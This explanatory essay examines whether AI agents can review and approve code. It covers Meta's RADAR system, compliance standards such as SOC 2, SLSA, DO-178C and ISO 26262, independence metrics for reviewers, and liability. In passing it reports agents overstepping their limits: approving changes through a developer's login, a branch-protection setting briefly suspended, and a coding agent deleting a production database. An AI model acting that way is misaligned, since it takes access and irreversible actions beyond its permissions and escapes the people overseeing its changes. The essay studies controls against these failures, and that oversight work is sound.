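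Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that mandatory human review is no longer worthwhile for most changes. He is a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm who helped repeat the N-version experiment with coding agents. His best argument is that human review of agents' code already provides little assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle mistake, and a person reading them will tend to approve if the tests pass. As agents write more, the review queue grows and each review gets quicker and shallower. He cites Microsoft research which concluded that code reviews do not find deep logical errors, and he estimates that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review. An agent reviewer can read the whole file, its history and its tests, and can run the program.

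Some companies' results fit this view. Clinton reports that the software company Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, and that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Other improvements could have contributed to that fall.

But weak human review doesn't make agents good reviewers. Monperrus acknowledges that no suitable benchmark compares human and agent reviewers, so claims about which are better rest on indirect evidence. The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* found only about a third of the known defects, and the paper concludes that agents should assist people rather than decide what merges. The results don't fully support that conclusion, because two of the three review systems tested could not run code or use tools, and a low score for agents doesn't show that people would have done better.

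To reduce missed defects, Monperrus proposes having several different agents review a change and requiring them all to agree. He also wants agents to report when they are unsure, so that a person can step in. Using several reviewers helps, but all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested missed the same 23 security flaws. Reporting uncertainty fails when an agent is confidently wrong, as Claude was when it stated the swapped aircraft fuel rules as official.

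Osmani agrees that people can no longer read every line, but he objects to a closed loop in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a third decides that the work is done. If the agents share blind spots, they can all be confident and wrong, and nobody is left who understands the change. He wants a person to own each merge, because a company can't hold a model responsible for an outage. People would read the changes that could do serious damage and check samples of the rest. He also argues that language-model reviewers rarely notice unwritten requirements.

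On accountability, Monperrus replies that companies already let automated tests and security scanners block or allow releases without a named person behind every verdict. He thinks questions about ethics and overall design belong in planning, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on smaller matters. This is a fair reply about who is responsible, but it doesn't help find requirements that everyone forgot.

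A third proposal is to move human review to the start. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* argues that people should review plans, constraints and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line changes. The shop's owner could do this for the discount rule by confirming the prices in an executable specification. A follow-up, Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, reports an objection that this only moves the problem if one agent writes both the code and the tests. The owner's confirmation helps only if the tests check the code against the confirmed prices.

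The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so the remaining dispute is mostly about routine changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that if one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains, but that making people read every line limits agents to human reading speed. Having people review a sample of changes is a reasonable compromise, and Monperrus's proposal needs something like it. He wants teams to track the share of defects that reach production despite an agent's approval, which requires someone to find those defects first.

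Anthropic combines these approaches. Some of its codebases require human approval for every change. In the others, people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward risky changes. Fresh sessions of the same model often miss the same defects, so Clinton's claim that narrowly focused review agents don't share biases and blind spots is too strong. These shared misses make the human sample more important.

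### Matching controls to the possible damage

Meta's RADAR is the largest documented system that adjusts review to risk. For changes that bots write with AI, it has three layers, and a failure at any of them sends the change to a person:

1. **Fixed rules.** The change must come from an approved source and must not touch open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting rules or anything that needs an extra review. Each set of instructions for Meta's coding agent needs a 60-day record without a production incident.
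2. **A risk score.** A model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Trusted sources qualify with the safest 50% of changes and others with the safest 20%. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5%.
3. **An AI review.** The reviewer must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find only changes of a safe kind, such as the removal of unused code.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Meta reverted these changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Much of that difference must come from selection, because RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of the incidents. Even before review, a change in that group would be more than 13 times as likely to cause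 an incident as one outside it. The figures are therefore evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, but not that its AI reviews them as well as a person would.

A smaller team can use the same idea without a trained risk model. For the web shop, it could look like this:

| Possible damage | Example | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Wording on a help page | Required checks and one review agent, whose approval can count | People audit a sample |
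| Noticeable but reversible | A new search filter | Tests based on the request, a reviewer that can run the program, and a merge queue | Gradual release with automatic rollback |
| Costly or hard to undo | The discount rule, refunds, customer data | A named person also confirms the expected results and approves the exact revision | Slower release, with monitoring of actual prices and a tested recovery plan |
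| Weakens other checks | Shared tests, merge scripts, agents' instructions, branch protection | A named person approves, and agents have no access to the settings | The team logs the change and repeats the test with known defects |

No study has tested this combination, though most of its parts appear in the systems described above. Meta uses a narrower version of the control in the last row. It doesn't automatically merge changes from any set of agent instructions with "test" in its name, so that agents can't alter the testing system without human oversight.

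The shop should assign each change to a row by what the code controls, and keep the list of assignments in a file whose changes only people can approve. Size is a poor guide, since the discount rule is only a few lines long. A change that belongs in two rows should get the stricter treatment.

Audits can then show whether a row is too strict or too lax. If people examine 300 randomly chosen help-page changes and find no serious defect, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes contain a serious defect its auditors would recognise. If they find even one, the shop has good reason to examine more changes and add that defect to the next test.

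## What audits, standards and law require

A team can choose most of these controls itself, but auditors, certification bodies and regulators can require some of them. Most of the rules they apply predate agents that can approve code. The rules differ on whether a change needs a second reviewer and whether that reviewer must be a person.

| Rule | Second reviewer? | Must it be a person? | Evidence | Does an agent on the author's model count? |
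|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 (audits of service companies) | Not in the criterion, though guidance recommends it | Not stated | Records that the company followed its own controls | Depends on the auditor |
| PCI DSS (card payments) | For manual code review | Yes, for manual review | Review and approval records | Possibly, as automated review |
| SLSA Source, level 4 (software supply chains) | Yes, two people must agree | Yes | The platform's record for each revision | No, unless the team exempts it |
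| in-toto (signed records of each step) | If the project's owners demand one | If the owners demand it | A signed statement for each step | Yes, if the owners allow it |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | For some objectives | A person or an equivalent tool | Verification records | Only as a qualified tool |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | For key safety documents | Yes | Reports on the reviews | No |
| EU AI Act | Not for code changes | No rule | Documentation of high-risk systems | No rule |
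| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | No rule | Documentation of the product's security | No rule |

### SOC 2 lets the company write its own control

In a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. Customers often ask for one before they hand over their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. The current version is *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023), with guidance revised in 2022. A company meets criterion CC8.1, which covers software changes, if it "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". The criterion does not mention a second reviewer or require a person to do any of these steps.

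Each company writes controls to meet the criterion, and the auditor assesses them. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists six controls under CC8.1. One requires review and approval of changes before they reach production, and another restricts who can move changes there. None specifies that the reviewer must be human or must differ from the author. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges only the design of the controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, for example by sampling merges.

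The guidance is stricter than the criterion. The audit firm Wolf & Company writes in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* that the 2022 revision stresses segregation of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. A coding agent that writes the tests for its own code would already break this if it were taken literally. But the guidance consists of "points of focus", and another accounting firm, AAFCPAs (2023), notes that a company can satisfy a criterion without having a control for every point.

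This wording does not settle whether a second session of the same model counts as someone else. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, posted on a forum run by the compliance company Vanta, RK asked whether anyone had passed an audit with only AI reviewers for some types of change, and whether the AI's pass or fail could count as the approval. The question suggests that practice is unsettled.

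TianPan.co (2026) argues that SOC 2 and similar rules assume that whoever approved a change understood it. Customers may well assume this, but CC8.1 doesn't require it, so the company's description of its control determines what an approval must show. The 71 approvals that agents submitted through Manji's account would show that Bashi AI's control had worked if the company described it as requiring approval from a second account, but not if it described it as requiring approval by a second engineer.

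The web shop also takes card payments, so it has to follow the card industry's standard, PCI DSS. Version 4.0.1 requires the shop to review its custom software for security flaws before release. If the shop does this manually, the reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the result. The shop can use automated review instead, but the standard doesn't specify whether a language model that reads code like a human reviewer counts as manual or automated. In either case, an authorised party has to approve the change.

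### SLSA requires two people

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for showing how software was produced. The *Source* section of version 1.2 sets four levels for source code. The first three cover version control, a reliable history and continuous enforcement of the team's own rules. Level 4 requires two or more "trusted persons" to agree to every change in a protected branch. The standard defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation to propose and approve changes, so an AI agent's approval doesn't count, whatever model it runs on.

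The person who uploads a change can count as one of the two trusted people. If a developer uploads the discount rule, only one colleague has to review it. If an agent uploads it under its own account, two people must review it, because the agent isn't a trusted person. But if the agent uses the developer's login, the record shows the developer as the uploader, and one review is enough. A team that gives its agents separate accounts, as Manji recommends, would therefore need one more human reviewer than a team that hides its agents behind people's accounts. SLSA recommends attributing activity to authenticated identities, but an agent that uses a developer's login is authenticated as that developer.

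In other respects, level 4 is well suited to agents. Both people must agree to the final revision, so a late edit by an agent also needs review. Approval for one branch doesn't normally carry over to another. If a team suspends a control, it can claim continuous enforcement only from a new revision onward. The ten-second suspension at Bashi AI would have broken such a claim, even though the settings page looked normal afterwards.

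SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. A trusted robot is automation whose identity and code no single person can influence, and SLSA's examples include Dependabot, a bot that updates the outside software a project depends on. A coding agent fits this definition poorly, since whoever writes its prompt influences what it does. Copilot's reviewer, for example, reads its instructions from the branch it is reviewing. But the organisation authorises its own robots, so a lenient team could still exempt an agent.

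### in-toto records who signed

Version 1.0.0 of the in-toto specification (in-toto, 2023) describes how to record the steps that produced a program, so that users can see which steps took place, "by whom and in what order". The project's owners sign a "layout", which lists who may perform each step and which files the step may use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a statement about it, called an attestation, and a verification tool compares the attestations with the layout. For example, if the layout allows only Alice to label a release, the tool rejects a release that Bob labelled.

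The owners decide whether the layout requires two reviewers, one or none, and whether an agent can be one of them. In a guest post for SLSA (2023), in-toto's maintainers show a sample "human-review" attestation. It contains the revision, the time, the result "PASSED" and a link to the review. These are nearly the same fields as in a GitHub approval, and they leave the same questions open. An agent with access to the lead developer's signing key could produce a valid "human-review" attestation.

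A draft extension, *Predicate Specification* (2026), would record whether a person, a person using AI or an agent alone wrote each commit. It would also record the model used, the agent's instructions and whether a human approved the result. This would help an auditor find changes that no person had approved, as long as whoever fills in the fields is honest.

### What independence means in aircraft and cars

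DO-178C (December 2011), the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels by how bad a failure could be. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Of these, 33 require independence. At level B, 21 of 69 do, and at level C, 8 of 62.

In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than the developer performs the verification. The standard's wording, reproduced with a Chinese translation in *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, also allows a tool to do the equivalent of human verification. *DAL A*, an encyclopedia entry on the previous version, DO-178B, adds that a tool that replaces human review must be qualified, meaning shown to be reliable enough for that job.

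A second agent isn't a person, so it could only count as a tool, and it would be difficult to qualify. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, every Claude reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, although some of the labels marking patches as wrong were disputed. The developer would probably also have to repeat the qualification whenever the vendor changed the model. The definition does not exclude people or tools that make the same mistakes as the developer, so two engineers who learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook would satisfy it.

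ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, comes closer to dealing with shared mistakes because it uses "independence" in two senses. One is organisational and applies to reviews of key safety documents. The reviewer must be a person, so a second agent doesn't qualify. Depending on the danger, that person must be someone other than the document's author, someone from a different team, or someone from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and release authority.

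The other sense of independence is technical and applies to parts of the vehicle. Two failures are dependent if the probability of both happening differs from the product of their separate probabilities, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Engineers look for common causes, such as a power supply that two sensors share, and for cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail. In a software pipeline, a shared model could be a common cause, and a misleading summary could start a cascade if the reviewer relies on it. By this standard, two agents running on the same model should not count as independent until someone has measured how often both miss the same defect.

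However, ISO 26262 does not apply this analysis to reviewers. It assesses software tools separately, considering whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely a later step is to catch the error. If that later step is another agent running on the same model, a carmaker should have little confidence that it will catch the error.

### Measuring independence

A general standard for verification, IEEE 1012, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two organisations can satisfy all three and still have the same blind spots because both license the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of author and reviewer with the ratio:

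ρ = miss rate on the author's own defects / miss rate on defects planted independently of the author

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates correlated errors. In the earlier example, where a tenth of defects were hard, a reviewer missed 10% of randomly planted defects but would miss 68% of the author's own, a ratio of 6.8. The ratio doesn't show why the reviewer misses more of the author's defects. If the planted defects are easier to find, the ratio will exceed 1 even for a reviewer unrelated to the author, so a team should compare several reviewers on the same two sets of defects.

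*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the three kinds of independence to agents. For technical independence, the verifier must not see the author's conversation, reasoning or tests. For managerial independence, the coding agent's orchestrator must not start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes a rule about incentives, because a verifier rewarded for passing checks would have the same reason as the author to approve the code.

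They tested part of this on three small services with 46 planted faults. A verifier in a fresh session detected more of the faults than the coding agent's own tests did, but a verifier from another provider detected no more than the fresh-session verifier. The study is too small to settle whether a second vendor helps, but it gives little support for requiring one. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which one agent writes the code and another writes the tests, with separate job queues and no shared history. The paper states that this "is not formal independence", since both agents may have the same blind spots or receive the same incomplete request.

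### Guidance on agents from NIST and OWASP

The 2022 Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, defines code review as a person looking directly at the code and code analysis as the use of tools. Organisations can choose one or both. A review agent seems to count as code analysis, so a company could follow the framework using only a review agent, without a person looking at the code.

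NIST has since started work on agents themselves. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions. Both were early proposals, and neither set rules for who may approve a merge.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, names the risks more directly in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025. The list includes abuse of identity and privileges, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let agents act without asking, so the agents work with the developer's full permissions. This guidance is voluntary, but an auditor or customer can ask whether a company follows it.

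*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, from the accounting firm PwC, recommends testing separation of duties across the combined actions of all the agents involved in a transaction. In the web shop, the coding agent may only write, the review agent may only approve and the merge agent may only merge, so each stays within its permissions. But if one orchestrator instructs all three, it effectively controls the whole change, which a check of each agent's permissions would not reveal.

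### What EU and US law covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or the safety of regulated products. As Ghanem explains, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively, intervene in them, stop them, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust automated output too much. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

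An internal pipeline that writes and tests a shop's code could become high-risk if the company also used it to evaluate its developers' performance, because the Act lists that use. Using agents doesn't by itself make the pipeline high-risk. If a pipeline builds a high-risk system, such as software that scores loan applicants, the company that provides the system needs documented procedures for design, testing and quality control, and has to set out who is responsible for what, but the Act doesn't require a second reviewer for each change to the code.

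The Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers were therefore willing to require two people where they saw a serious risk to individuals, but they did not extend the requirement to software changes.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and other products with digital elements that companies supply in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to test and review their products' security regularly, but the Act doesn't require a person to do it.

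The Act doesn't cover a test pipeline that a company uses only internally, because the pipeline isn't a product on the market, but it may cover the software the pipeline builds. An ordinary shopping website usually isn't covered, but if the shop offers a phone app, the app and the server code it needs to work probably are. The wrong discount limit would still not be a violation in itself, because it is a pricing mistake, not a security flaw.

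In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. In practice, this includes controls over changes to the software that produces the figures. Meta's RADAR system leaves code under such rules to human reviewers. Newer commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is not yet clear whether they will cover how the companies approve code changes.

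### Who answers for a merge that no person decided

Suppose an agent approves the wrong discount limit, another merges it, and 400 customers each pay €10 too much. The shop owes them €4,000 under its contracts with them, and they don't need to know whether a person or an agent changed the price. An agent can't owe the money instead, because it isn't a legal person under current law.

Employers are generally responsible to outsiders for the work their employees do for them, but the developer whose name is on the approval may still face consequences inside the company. This could be unfair if an agent used the developer's login, because the developer may never have seen the change. The person who decided that agents could approve pricing code had more control over the outcome. Ghanem argues that accountability requires real authority over the process, along with the information, competence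 and time to use it. A developer with hundreds of approvals a day in their name can't have enough time.

The tool's vendor is the hardest to hold liable. Vendors' contracts typically make the customer responsible for using the output and limit damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the overcharged customers. Someone injured by faulty software in a car could claim against the manufacturer, which might then try to recover the money from the vendor of its coding agent.

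Vendors sometimes accept responsibility publicly without a legal ruling. After a coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, the vendor's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. Ghanem recounts that the company then separated development and production data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

### Proposed rules and what they would cost

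The simplest proposal is to forbid agents from approving their own work. In an article from ReversingLabs, a software security company, security specialist Jeff Williams suggests that an agent should be able to open a pull request but not commit to main, approve its own pull requests, change the automated test setup, retrieve production secrets or deploy. This closes the most obvious gap, but a second agent running on the same model could still approve the change.

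Requiring a set number of people to approve each merge would prevent that. TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, describes a tool called OpenFab that turns a request into a specification with automatic checks, produces the code and signs a record of how it did so. OpenFab can also enforce such an approval rule, for example by requiring two out of five people to approve.

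Sion and April propose that people approve the evidence instead of reading all the code. Before an agent writes anything, a person approves a "verification contract" that sets out the evidence needed for each requirement. For the discount rule, this could include showing that an order of exactly €100 costs €90. The verifier later reports what it confirmed, what failed and what it could not check, and a person decides on the release. The coding agent receives examples of failures but never the tests themselves, so it can't write code just to pass them. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks instead of the amount of code. But the study gave its verifiers the specification directly and produced no contracts or reports, so it doesn't show that people make better decisions with them.

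The main objection to requiring more human review is speed. In Anderson's *Collapsing the Security Review Cycle*, a security auditor describes a client that ships critical network code every two weeks. The auditor's firm would normally set aside four weeks to review that much code. With one team working at its normal pace, the firm would be six months behind after six months. AI has sped up the auditors too, but less than it has sped up the developers.

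Requiring two people to review every change takes much more time at larger companies. Anthropic's main repository receives more than 30,000 changes a day. If each reviewer spent ten minutes on every change, the reviews would take more than 10,000 hours a day, or the full eight-hour workday of more than 1,250 people. The requirement would probably lead people to approve more changes without checking them.

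The software company Salesforce favours automatic rules that block risky patterns in pull requests, and rejects adding more reviewers or reviews. Such rules are fast and don't share a language model's blind spots. But they catch only the patterns they were written to catch, so a general rule against risky code would miss a bug that denies a discount to an order of exactly €100 when that order qualifies.

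Ghanem proposes a way to keep most of the agents' speed. An accountable person decides in advance which actions agents may take alone, allowing only those the company can reverse in time, and people audit these actions afterwards. All other actions wait for approval. For software changes, a workable rule could require companies to identify agents in their records, name the person who sets these limits, and have a person approve changes that could do serious or irreversible damage. This would take far less work than having two people review every change. Its weakness is that each company would probably decide for itself which changes are serious.
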